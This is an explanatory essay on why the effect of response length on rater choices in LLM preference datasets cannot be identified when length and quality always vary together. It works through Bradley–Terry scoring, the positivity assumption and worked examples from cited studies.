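# Positivity violations when length and quality never vary independently in preference data

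## Preference comparisons and the question of what length does

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a rater chose. Companies that build large language models use this data to train the models towards what people like, and to rank models against each other. In many of these datasets, the longer response wins more often. Raters may be rewarding the length itself, or the fuller content that usually comes with it. In some datasets, nobody can tell which, however many comparisons there are, because the longer response is nearly always the better one too. These datasets violate what statisticians call positivity, the condition that every length difference of interest must be possible at every difference in quality.

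### Where the comparisons come from

The responses usually come from language models. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers prefer to collect comparisons on the output of the model they are training, or of closely related models, because each model family has its own writing style. Some teams instead construct each pair by prompting a model once with an instruction, such as to start every sentence with the letter g, and once without it. They then record the response that follows the instruction as the preferred one.

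The choices come from more varied sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets labeled in different ways. In the first, human annotators chose between answers to open-ended questions. In the second, upvotes on a technical forum determined the winners. In the third, a model wrote one reply under a prompt asking for helpful output and one under a prompt asking for unhelpful output, and the first was labeled as preferred without any comparison. Choices also come from language models acting as judges and from users of chat products, who occasionally see two answers side by side and click on one.

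In some interfaces, raters mark how strongly they prefer the winner on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a single bit before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only better than the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong.

Developers mainly use the data to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for how much a rater would like the response. They then tune the language model to produce responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other use is ranking models. Public sites such as Arena collect votes between competing models' answers and turn them into a leaderboard. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's own leaderboard for French-language prompts.

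### From choices to scores

Both uses rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item gets a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For responses A and B with scores a and b:

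P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, because only the difference between the scores affects the probability. Log-odds are often easier to work with. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and in this model they always equal the difference between the scores. Here, the logarithm of 0.69/0.31 is about 0.8.

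A reward model scores individual responses. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual winner. In the case above, the penalty is 0.37 if A won and 1.17 if B won. A leaderboard instead gives each language model a single score for everything it writes.

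The penalty depends only on which response won, not on why. If length helps predict the winner, training will make the scores depend on length, whether or not any rater cared about it. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on the length of the output. On open-ended questions, a panel of AI judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time, against 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. The researchers concede that the judges may themselves have favoured length, so the near-tie is weaker evidence about what people prefer than about how little the learned reward added.

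### The question about length

Since only differences in score matter, we can describe a comparison by differences as well. The length gap is the length of the first response minus the length of the second, and the quality gap is the same subtraction for quality. If the first response has 300 words and the second has 100, the length gap is +200, and swapping them makes it −200. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) enters both length in characters and the share of content that the other response lacks as response A's value minus response B's. Unlike length, which can be counted, quality needs a stand-in, such as a rubric score or an expert's rating.

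The effect of length at fixed quality is how much a response's chance of winning would change if someone made it longer without changing its quality. This is a causal question rather than a matter of counting wins, because it concerns something that did not happen. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe it using potential outcomes, where a rater has a potential choice for every pair of texts they might have read, and the dataset records only the choice for the pair they did read.

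A person asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. A 40-word answer is that it can, if it is cooled quickly, frozen the same day, and reheated until it steams. A 240-word answer repeats that advice and adds how long the rice keeps, how to portion it, and why rice left out on the counter can make people ill. The rater picks the long one, perhaps because of the warning about the counter, or perhaps because 240 words looked like more effort. Finding out what length does would require the rater to choose between the 40-word answer and a third one that stretches the same advice to 240 words with preamble and restatement.

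The question of what length does at fixed quality only makes sense if "quality" excludes length itself, though it should include content. If a rater counts brevity as part of quality, the stretched answer is worse by definition. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in a response, which tends to grow with length. The effect of length at fixed quality is the effect of changing length while holding both constant. It may well be negative. When the same researchers repeated a GPT-4 answer so that it appeared three times, an AI judge preferred ordinary answers to it more often than not. But repetition is itself a defect, so this test does not isolate the effect of length, and a different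 kind of padding might have done better.

### What the raw win rates leave open

The observation that longer responses win shows none of this. The pattern is common, though the length gap varies. In clinical comparisons, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that winning responses are systematically longer than losing ones. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the difference is slight, with chosen responses averaging about 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

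Researchers disagree about why longer responses tend to be preferred. *Preferred, Not Safer* takes the pattern as a sign of verbosity bias, a preference for length itself. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that short responses are more common among the rejected responses in its own data, but does not conclude that this shows bias, because a more extensive response often contains more useful information in long-form writing. Either interpretation could be right for either dataset, since both would produce the same win rate.

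A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if the cause has no effect. Thoroughness confounds the effect of length on preference. Thorough responses take more words, and raters like them, so longer responses would win more often even if raters paid no attention to length. Confounding can also hide a dislike of length. If raters dislike long texts but like thorough ones, the second preference may outweigh the first, and longer responses will then win more often. Raters' own characteristics can also be confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do.

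The natural remedy is to find comparisons where the two responses are equal in quality but differ in length, and count how often the longer one wins. If it wins half the time, length has no effect at that length gap, and if it wins 60% of the time, length adds about 0.4 to the log-odds of winning.

Estimating the effect of length requires holding quality fixed, and matching on other variables is not enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges rating medical answers, compares answers to the same question by the same judge and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Within a question, doubling an answer's length was still associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Lenient judges and wordy questions therefore cannot explain the association, but thoroughness still could, since two answers to one question can differ in how much they cover.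 Hu and colleagues match on length instead. Their benchmark picks a reference answer of about the same length as the answer under test, so that the judge compares content at equal length. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it does not estimate the effect of extra length at equal content.

Equally good responses of different lengths may also be hard to find. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a complete answer often needs elaboration, which makes answers that are both complete and succinct rare.

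### Imprecise answers and unidentified ones

Having few comparisons that vary length while holding quality fixed is a different problem from having none, because more data would make the estimate more precise. Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons between equally good responses that differ by 200 words, and the longer response wins 60. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 50% to 70%, so length might have almost no effect or a considerable one. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 61%.

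Now take 1,000 comparisons in which the longer response is, every time, 200 words longer and also one rubric point better. Suppose that it wins 700 of them. Its win rate of 70% is fairly precise already, with an interval from 67% to 73%, and 100,000 such comparisons would pin it down to a fraction of a point. In log-odds the advantage is 0.85. If length and quality each add something to a response's score, their two contributions must sum to 0.85, and beyond that the data impose nothing:

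- Quality may contribute the whole 0.85. A longer response of equal quality would then win 50% of the time.
- Length may contribute all of it, in which case that response would win 70%.
- Quality may contribute 1.25 while length takes away 0.40, and then it would win only 40%.

These three accounts differ on whether length helps at all, but each predicts a 70% win rate for every comparison in the dataset. Another million comparisons of the same kind would fit all three equally well, so the effect of length is unidentified.

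Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give the simplest version of the idea, in which a quantity varies around an average equal to one unknown number minus another. We can learn the difference from observations, but infinitely many pairs of numbers produce it. We can determine the two numbers only with an outside assumption, such as that one is three times the other.

The distinction goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term identification in 1949. He proposed setting sampling error aside by imagining that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution behind the observations, then seeing what still cannot be concluded. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that statistical problems diminish as observations accumulate, whereas reducing identification problems requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. For the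 1,000 comparisons above, a different kind of data would mean something like the stretched answer about rice.

In the intermediate case, the comparisons exist but are scarce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this case with two other features, truthfulness and instruction-following. They trained reward models on datasets in which the two features were increasingly correlated, then tested the models on pairs where the features favored different responses. Accuracy on those pairs fell from 64.5% with no correlation in training to 57.8% at a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the damage. They class this as a statistical problem because exceptions to the correlation still occurred and unlimited data would supply enough of them. If the correlation were perfect, no amount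 of data would contain any exceptions.

Real preference data can come very close to that limit. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 choices practising attorneys made between legal documents. The longer document was also the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons.

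## What positivity requires, and why the effect is unidentified without it

The other 0.7% comes to about 11 comparisons. How much an analyst can conclude from so few depends on how we use the choices raters made to infer what they would choose in comparisons they never saw. That inference usually assumes consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and positivity. Positivity fails when length and quality always vary together.

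### From recorded choices to the effect of length

Epidemiologists use this argument to estimate the effects of treatments from existing records when nobody has run a trial. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write it out line by line and name the premise behind each step. It carries over to preference data with a little notation. Let L be the length gap and Q the quality gap, and let W equal 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Let W(l) be the result there would have been if the length gap had been l and the quality gap had stayed as it was. Then, among comparisons with quality gap q:

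P(W(l) = 1 | Q = q)

= P(W(l) = 1 | L = l, Q = q), by no unmeasured confounding and positivity

= P(W = 1 | L = l, Q = q), by consistency

The first line is about hypothetical choices, but the last uses only recorded ones. With q = 0 and l = +200, the last line is the win rate of the longer response among pairs of equally good responses that differ by 200 words. We can average over several quality gaps by repeating the calculation at each one and weighting the results by how common each gap is.

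Consistency means that when a comparison actually has length gap l, the recorded choice is W(l). But there are many ways to make a text longer. Two hundred words of preamble and two hundred words of repetition both produce a length gap of +200, and a rater may mind one more than the other. W(+200) then has no single value until the analyst specifies the kind of lengthening. A rewrite can also change more than length. Yang and colleagues had a model write longer versions of some of their weaker legal documents, and they warn that this may have altered the quality too.

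No unmeasured confounding means that, among comparisons with the same quality gap, the actual length gap is independent of how the rater would have chosen at any given length gap. This assumption fails if the analyst doesn't record who the rater was, because the medical experts from earlier receive long answers and also like them more than other people do.

The same step requires positivity. To move from the first line to the second, we narrow from all comparisons with quality gap q to those that also have length gap l, so some such comparisons must exist.

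### Positivity for comparisons

For a treatment that people either take or do not take, Zivich and colleagues require both options to have at least some minimum probability, above zero, at every combination of background characteristics in the population. Length needs a slightly different definition because it takes so many values. The chance that two responses differ by exactly 217 words is tiny, and it is zero if we treat length as continuous. Statisticians therefore use a density, which is probability per unit of length. Adapted from the standard form for continuous treatments in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025), the condition is:

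f(l | q) > 0 for every length gap l and every quality gap q of interest

Here f(l | q) is the density of the length gap among comparisons with quality gap q. If f(+200 | 0) is 0.001 per word, about 1% of the comparisons between equally good responses fall within a ten-word band around +200. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (Zhang, Chen and Giessing, 2024), which requires the density to stay above a fixed floor. A density that is positive everywhere can still be so low in places that an estimate there relies on a handful of comparisons.

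Positivity has to hold only at the values of interest. To estimate the effect of 200 extra words at equal quality, we need comparisons only near l = +200 and q = 0. We don't need data to estimate the baseline, because two responses that match in both length and quality each win half the time by symmetry, provided the order of display makes no difference.

The legal dataset satisfies positivity for some questions but not for others. Yang and colleagues generated documents at three intended levels of quality, and the attorneys compared documents from different levels. If the intended level serves as the quality measure, the dataset contains no comparisons between equally good documents. The two documents in a comparison differed in length by 3 to 3,171 words, but the better one was nearly always longer. The dataset therefore has many comparisons in which the better document was 300 or 900 words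 longer, but almost none in which it was shorter.

Positivity fails completely in the 1,000 comparisons from earlier, where the longer response was always 200 words longer and one rubric point better. Suppose we want to know how often the better response would win if both were the same length. The last line of the argument requires the win rate among comparisons with L = 0 and Q = +1, but there are none, so the win rate is zero divided by zero. According to *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020), positivity ensures that we are not "conditioning on a zero-probability event". The first line of the argument still has an answer, because raters would choose one response or the other if someone showed them such a pair, but we can't identify that answer from these data.

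### Three scoring rules that fit the same choices

All 1,000 of those comparisons have gaps of the same size, but more varied gaps would not help as long as length and quality keep moving together. Suppose we scale both from 0 to 1, and every response in the dataset has a quality equal to its length, so that all the responses lie on a diagonal line when we plot quality against length. Suppose also that we have unlimited comparisons covering every part of this line, and they show that scores rise by 2 from one end to the other.

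Here are three rules that could produce those scores:

- score = 2 × length
- score = 2 × quality
- score = 4 × quality − 2 × length

Raters reward only length under the first rule and only quality under the second. Under the third, they penalize length but reward quality enough to make up for it. When length equals quality, all three rules give a response the same score. A response with length and quality both at 0.8 scores 1.6, and one with both at 0.3 scores 0.6, so each rule predicts that raters will prefer the 0.8 response 73% of the time.

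A padded response with length 0.8 and quality 0.3 is 0.5 longer than a plain response with length 0.3 and quality 0.3, but no better. The padded response scores 1 higher than the plain one under the first rule, the same under the second, and 1 lower under the third.

| Comparison | 2 × length | 2 × quality | 4 × quality − 2 × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 against 0.3, both on the line | 73% | 73% | 73% |
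| 0.9 against 0.7, both on the line | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Padded response against plain one | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The first two rows show the kind of comparison the dataset contains, and the last row shows the effect of length at fixed quality. All three rules therefore incur the same penalty in training, so the penalty alone provides no basis for choosing among them.

Any rule of the form a × length + b × quality fits as well as these three if a and b add up to 2. For example, 4.4 × length − 2.4 × quality gives the padded response a 90% win rate. By choosing a suitably, we can get any win rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so the comparisons do not rule out any of these rates.

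New comparisons from the same line would not reveal the difference either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes this danger for held-out tests of learned rewards in general.

Zhang and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a treatment T always equals one of the background variables, S. The formulas T + 2S and 2T + S then both give an outcome of 3S in every observation. But raising T alone by one unit would raise the outcome by one under the first formula and by two under the second.

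*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a study of attempts to remove biases from reward models, points out that comparisons can determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant doesn't affect win rates. The three rules above, however, give different win rates, and a developer who trains a language model on the first rule will get a wordier model than one who trains it on the third.

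### Why chains of comparisons do not help

The Bradley–Terry model often lets us rank two responses that nobody compared directly. If we know the log-odds that A beats B and the log-odds that B beats C, we add them to get the log-odds that A beats C. Perhaps a long enough chain of comparisons could connect the padded response to the plain one.

No chain of comparisons can reach the padded response, because each comparison in the dataset joins two responses on the line. Adding up the log-odds along a chain cancels the scores in between and leaves the difference between the scores at its two ends. Both ends are on the line, so this difference is twice the distance between them under all three rules.

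A single pairing that includes the padded response would distinguish the three rules, if enough raters voted on it. Suppose we pair the padded response with one whose length and quality are both 0.5. Under the three rules, the padded response would win 65%, 40%, or 20% of the time, so a hundred votes would be enough. Suppose it wins 40%, which is −0.4 in log-odds. The existing comparisons already show that a response at 0.5 beats one at 0.3 by 0.4 in log-odds. These sum to zero, so the padded response would win half its comparisons with the plain one, which means length has no effect here.

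So we can compare the padded response with one of different quality, as long as we already know that response's score relative to the plain one. This relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a response has the same score in every comparison. Comparing the padded and plain responses directly would not require that assumption.

### Positivity for features of a text

Raters read whole texts, not just two numbers for length and quality. For whole texts, positivity would require every pair to have some chance of appearing in the data, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard as infeasible. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^120 sequences of 40 words. Most are gibberish, but no dataset could cover even the sensible ones.

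They therefore replace it with two assumptions about latent features, which are properties of a text, such as truthfulness, that the analyst has to infer from the wording. The first, latent sufficiency, is that texts influence choices only through these features. The second, latent positivity, is that every combination of these features has some chance of occurring. No particular text then has to appear twice, because a reward model can learn about truthful but unhelpful answers from any answers with those features.

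Latent positivity is a much weaker requirement, but it can still fail. The paper's example is completeness and conciseness, which resembles the problem with length and quality. The three-rules example has just two features, and only the combinations on the diagonal occur. However, latent positivity still held in the paper's experiments with correlated features.

Positivity is harder to meet with a longer list of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar insist that the list include everything that influences choices, because leaving out a feature can bias the estimates for the others. But ten two-level features have 1,024 combinations, and each additional one doubles the number.

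Adjusting for the entire text would leave no room for a confounder inside it, but it would also violate positivity. Gui and Veitch (2022) illustrate the problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* with the effect of writing a polite email rather than a rude one on how quickly the recipient replies. The full text determines whether the email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is always 0 or 1. Two full texts likewise determine the length gap between them, so positivity also fails when an analyst estimates the effect of length while adjusting for both texts.

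Lamparth and colleagues make a different assumption, which they call feature realizability. For almost every response and each feature, there must be another response that differs only in that feature. They consider even this fragile for natural language. For example, a response's length limits how many exclamation marks it can contain.

Positivity requires more than the existence of a response. In the rice example, anyone could write the 240-word answer that adds only preamble and restatement, but positivity fails if the models that produced the dataset never write answers like that. The remedy depends on whether nobody can write the missing response or the models merely did not, but the effect of length is unidentified in both cases.

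### Unmeasured confounders and small samples

An unmeasured confounder causes a different problem from a lack of positivity, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that raters like bulleted lists, longer responses tend to contain them, and the rubric ignores them. A dataset could have 10,000 comparisons at every combination of length gap and quality gap, and the longer of two equally good responses might still win 60% of the time purely because of the lists. The last line of the identification argument would then have a definite value, but it would not equal the first line. Recording which responses contain lists, and comparing responses that match in this respect, would solve the problem.

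In the three-rules example, raters respond only to length and quality, and we know both exactly, so there is no other variable to record. We still cannot tell the rules apart. An analyst can also see a positivity violation, unlike an unmeasured confounder, in a plot of length gap against quality gap. It appears as an empty region, though what counts as empty depends on the quality measure.

A small sample is hard to distinguish from a lack of positivity, because both can leave some combinations of characteristics and treatment unobserved. Zivich and colleagues give an invented sample in which 15 people share the same characteristics and all 15 took the treatment. The sample might have come from either of two populations. In one, people with these characteristics can never go untreated. In the other, 1% of them do. If 15 such people are sampled from the second population, there is an 86% chance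 that all of them were treated, so the sample will usually look like one from the first. Zivich and colleagues call the problem in the first population one of identifiability, and in the second one of estimability. Telling them apart takes background knowledge about how people come to be treated.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) makes the same distinction for text and describes another way the milder problem can arise. Irrelevant words in a text can make the treatment look predictable even when the true confounders don't determine it. The effect is still identified, but the estimates become unstable.

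Suppose that none of 1,000 comparisons contains two equally good responses that differ by 200 words. The process that generates the responses may never produce such pairs, or it may produce them up to about 0.3% of the time, since at that rate a sample of 1,000 still has a 5% chance of missing them all. Collecting 100,000 comparisons would yield none of these pairs if the true rate is zero, but about 300 if it is 0.3%, which is enough to estimate the longer response's win rate to within six percentage points.

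### Assumptions that could replace positivity

Positivity is sufficient for identification when the other two premises hold, but it is not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their own assumptions are also sufficient but not necessary. An analyst who lacks comparisons in which length and quality vary independently can try to compensate with stronger assumptions.

The most common assumption is that length and quality each add a fixed amount to the score per unit, as in many regressions. For responses that lie exactly on the line, this assumption does not rule out any of the three rules, because they all already have that form.

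Zhang and colleagues show that an assumption of this type does help when length varies at least a little at each level of quality. Suppose that responses lie within 0.1 of the line, so that a response with quality 0.3 can have any length from 0.2 to 0.4. By comparing equally good responses, we can then learn how steeply the score rises with length around 0.3, then around 0.4 from slightly better responses, and so on up to 0.8. If the contributions of length and quality simply add, the slope at a given length is the same at every level of quality. We can then add up the slopes to find how much the score changes when a response of quality 0.3 grows from length 0.3 to 0.8, although no response of that quality is longer than 0.4.

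The additivity assumption is the weak point. Raters may forgive padding in a detailed answer but resent it in a thin one, and these data would show little sign of this because none of the thin answers is long. The method also needs the variation around the line. Without that variation, Zhang and colleagues can derive only a range of possible effects, and they must first assume a limit on how much the background variables contribute.

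Another possibility, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention, is to use data from several environments. Suppose a second dataset comes from a wordier model, with quality always half the length and the score rising by 1.5 per unit of length. If raters apply one rule of the form a × length + b × quality in both datasets, then a + b = 2 and a + b/2 = 1.5. Neither dataset alone determines a and b, but together they give a = 1 and b = 1, so the padded response beats the plain one 62% of the time. If the raters in the second dataset were less patient with long texts than those in the first, these values would be wrong, even though the two lines would fit just as well.

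*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a method can recover the features that legitimately drive preferences, assuming they are statistically independent of the spurious feature. That assumption is a poor substitute for positivity when the spurious feature is length and the legitimate one is thoroughness, because the two are strongly dependent. If quality always rises with length in the data, a representation that kept only what is independent of length would discard quality as well.

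Developers can also build comparisons whose winner they think they know. Lamparth and colleagues discuss a method that pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as losers. A long answer to the wrong question is long without being good, so these comparisons do include combinations of length and quality that are missing from the original data. But the labels come from a rule that the developers wrote, so they don't reflect how raters react to length. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues argue that isolating a feature's direct effect on the reward requires either an intervention or independence assumptions too strong for preference data to justify.

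The last option is to ask an easier question. Zivich and colleagues suggest limiting the population to people who could receive either treatment, or replacing the effect with one that needs fewer combinations. An analyst of preference data could study only the quality gaps where the length gap varies. If it varies at none of them, as on the line, the analyst can still estimate how often a response that is both longer and better will win.

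## Why long responses are nearly always the more thorough ones

Short, thorough responses are missing from preference data mostly because nobody can write them, and long, thin ones because language models hardly ever do.

### Impossible combinations and neglected ones

Epidemiologists draw a similar distinction between types of positivity violations, which Zivich and colleagues trace to a 2010 commentary by Westreich and Cole. Petersen, Porter and colleagues cover both types in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (2010), saying that violations occur when some subgroups "rarely or never" receive a treatment of interest.

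Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, give examples of structural and random positivity violations. In the first, researchers want to know whether a workplace chemical increases mortality. They have to adjust for whether people are off work, because people who are off work are more often ill. The violation is structural because nobody encounters the chemical while off work, so no sample of any size will contain an exposed person who was off work. The second example comes from a real dataset on smoking and weight gain, in which none of the four white women aged 66 quit smoking. Women of 66 can quit, and the dataset includes white women who quit at 65 and at 69. The gap at 66 is an accident of sampling, which they call a random violation.

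Some cases are harder to classify. Doctors avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy to it, but they occasionally make mistakes, so the probability that such a patient receives it is slightly above zero. Zivich and colleagues are still willing to call this a structural violation.

Preference data need a different line between structural and sampling violations than epidemiological records do. Epidemiologists who work from existing records cannot choose how patients were treated, but developers can choose how to produce responses. A violation in preference data is therefore structural only if nobody can write the missing response. If somebody could, but the process behind the dataset rarely or never produced it, the violation is a sampling one. For example, the lack of padded answers from a model that never pads is a sampling violation, even though it looks structural, because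 the model could write a padded answer if asked.

### A minimum length but no maximum

Suppose a good answer about freezing rice has to make twelve points and give a reason for each. A 40-word answer would have about three words per point, which is too few to include the reasons. Nobody can write a good answer at that length, so the absence of such answers from a dataset is a structural violation. A 240-word answer that makes only two of the points is easy to write by adding a preamble and some repetition. If a dataset has no answers like that, it has a sampling violation.

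Covering a given set of points takes a minimum number of words, but it can always take more. If each point takes at least 15 words, twelve points take at least 180. A 40-word answer can then make at most two points, while a 400-word answer can make anywhere from none to 26. Short, thorough responses are therefore missing from every dataset, while long responses that cover little are missing only if nobody has added any.

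Comparisons are less restricted than single responses because they involve two texts. To isolate length, we could compare a 40-word response that makes two points with a 240-word response that makes the same two points, since both are possible. Discordant comparisons, in which the longer response is worse, are also possible. For example, a 180-word response could make twelve points and a 400-word response only two. In this example, any length gap can occur with any coverage gap, as long as the responses are allowed to contain enough padding.

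We can ask how raters would score a 180-word answer with twelve points if the same content took 400 words, but not if it took 40, because twelve points don't fit in 40 words. The effect of length at fixed coverage is therefore defined for lengthening a dense answer but not for shortening it. Lengthening is the case that matters to a developer who worries that raters reward excess words.

Preference data from capable models contains almost no long responses with little information, because these models usually add information when they write more. Hu and colleagues found that the amount of information in GPT-4's answers rose with their word count. To get longer answers without more information, they had to copy an answer several times or instruct GPT-4 to fill its answer with broad, unrelated details. GPT-4 complied, so it can pad its answers but usually doesn't.

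Developers strengthen the link between length and quality when they prompt models for better answers. Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for a "richly detailed" response that is also relevant and logical. With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written under this prompt beat GPT-4's ordinary answers 70% of the time on a standard set of instructions. Using such a prompt to generate the preferred responses in a preference dataset will tend to make those responses longer too.

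### Correctness, coverage and overall judgment

These verdicts assume that quality means coverage. If it means correctness alone, there is almost no minimum length, since "Yes, if you cool it quickly" is a correct answer to the question about the rice.

Length and correctness can easily vary independently in answers to math problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a small language model attempt each of a set of grade-school problems 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They also asked the model to make the correct answers wordier, which raised their average to 477 words. Fein and colleagues used these answers to test reward models, but the answers also show that, for these problems, there is no structural obstacle to comparing right and wrong answers of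 similar length, or right answers of very different lengths.

However, the long versions appeared only on request, so even in mathematics a dataset of ordinary answers might contain few of them. The long versions may also explain the steps more fully than the originals. An analyst who counts explanation as part of quality could not then treat the two versions as equally good, and would consider a bare number an incomplete answer.

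If quality means the rater's overall judgment, the effect of length at fixed quality is zero by definition. An overall judgment already includes whatever the rater feels about length, so two responses the rater likes equally will each win half the time, whatever their lengths. This holds even for a rater who loves long answers, since the shorter response would need some other merit to be liked equally.

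Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting quality into desirability and information mass. They define desirability as the probability that a judge will accept a response, and measure information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the response remains unpredictable to someone who knows the question. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two.

Hu and colleagues tested desirability and information mass separately. In one experiment, they kept information mass about the same and asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose. These all won far less than half the time against its ordinary answers, while answers written to be relevant or logical won more than half. In another, they asked for concise and detailed answers without mentioning desirability, and the detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst. They conclude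 that length affects the win rate mainly through information mass.

The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Asking for detail adds both words and information, so the comparison of concise and detailed answers has the same gap as the datasets it is supposed to explain. The verbose answers add words without information, but they are also less desirable, as are the copied ones. None of the tests changes length while holding both parts of quality, information and desirability, fixed.

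### What "longer at the same quality" could mean

It is not obvious what such a test would look like, because adding preamble, repeating points and loosening the wording are different changes, even though all three can lengthen an answer without changing its points. Looser wording, for example, can turn "Cool the rice quickly" into "It is a good idea to make sure that you let the rice cool down quickly", which takes 16 words instead of four.

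Hernán and Robins discuss the same difficulty with body weight. They imagine making a man named Zeus gain 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains it by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. "Weight gain of 20 kg" is therefore too vague to have a single effect on his survival. A researcher can make the question precise by specifying how he gains the weight, but will then be studying the effect of exercise or diet. Likewise, an analyst who specifies how a response is lengthened will learn the effect of preamble or of repetition, not simply the effect of length.

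How much this matters depends on how raters read. In another of Hernán and Robins's examples, an employer looks at an applicant's résumé and photograph before deciding whether to offer an interview. The employer reacts to the applicant's appearance, so how the applicant gained weight may make no difference. Similarly, if a rater glances at two answers and picks the one that fills more of the screen, any kind of lengthening would have the same effect. A rater who reads every word will react differently to a polite preamble than to a repeated paragraph.

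Complete precision is unnecessary. Hernán and Robins point out that a study of running doesn't need to specify whether people circle the park clockwise, because experts agree the direction doesn't matter. The exact words of a preamble probably don't matter much either, though only an experiment could confirm that.

A precisely defined change may also be absent from the data. Suppose researchers define a heart transplant as one performed by a surgeon with at least ten recent transplants, but every surgeon in their data has done between five and nine. Hernán and Robins count this as a lack of positivity. The researchers could still proceed if they assumed surgeons learn nothing relevant after their fifth transplant. A similar assumption would be hard to defend if every surgeon had done only one.

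The equivalent assumption for preference data is that 200 words of new advice affect a rater the same way as 200 words of preamble. This is even harder to defend, because new advice changes the coverage the analyst wanted to hold fixed.

### Thirty legal tasks

Yang and colleagues' legal dataset shows how a sensible design can link length and quality almost perfectly. Its 30 tasks are typical of large commercial law firms, such as writing a memo on how a merger affects employees' shares. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents from one template, which specified the level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The template set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and nothing else in it changed.

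The model wrote 50 versions of each document at each level. For each task that a lawyer judged by comparison, the lawyer received one document from each level and chose between the documents in each of the three pairs. The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience.

Yang and colleagues had some evidence that the levels differed in quality. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating the differences and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good ones to intermediate ones in 67. Some other methods produced up to 90% agreement, but the researchers wanted difficult choices. GPT-5.4's verdicts are weak support, though, because an AI judge that simply favoured longer documents would also have preferred the higher levels.

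Average length rose with the intended level in every one of the 30 tasks. In a typical task, excellent documents were 1.38 times as long as good ones and 1.99 times as long as intermediate ones, and good documents were 1.41 times as long as intermediate ones. The lengths of individual documents varied, but seldom by enough to reverse the order, so only about 11 of the 1,530 comparisons are discordant.

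The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, close to the 70% in the invented example of 1,000 comparisons. The advantage is about 0.70 in log-odds, and, as in the example, either quality or length could account for all of it.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between judges. When Yang and colleagues gave the documents to AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better one 89% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%. Claude Opus 4.8 may be the better judge of legal writing, or it may favor longer documents more strongly.

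The size of the length gap offers little help. Yang and colleagues divided the comparisons into four groups of nearly equal size:

| Difference in words | Comparisons | Better document chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 3–337 | 383 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 383 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 382 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 382 | 65.7% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about five points, and a statistical test showed no clear trend. If the lawyers rewarded every additional word, we would expect the longer document to win more often as the gap in length grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. But the tasks differ, and 300 extra words could double the length of an email while barely lengthening a long memo. The documents within each row may also differ in quality.

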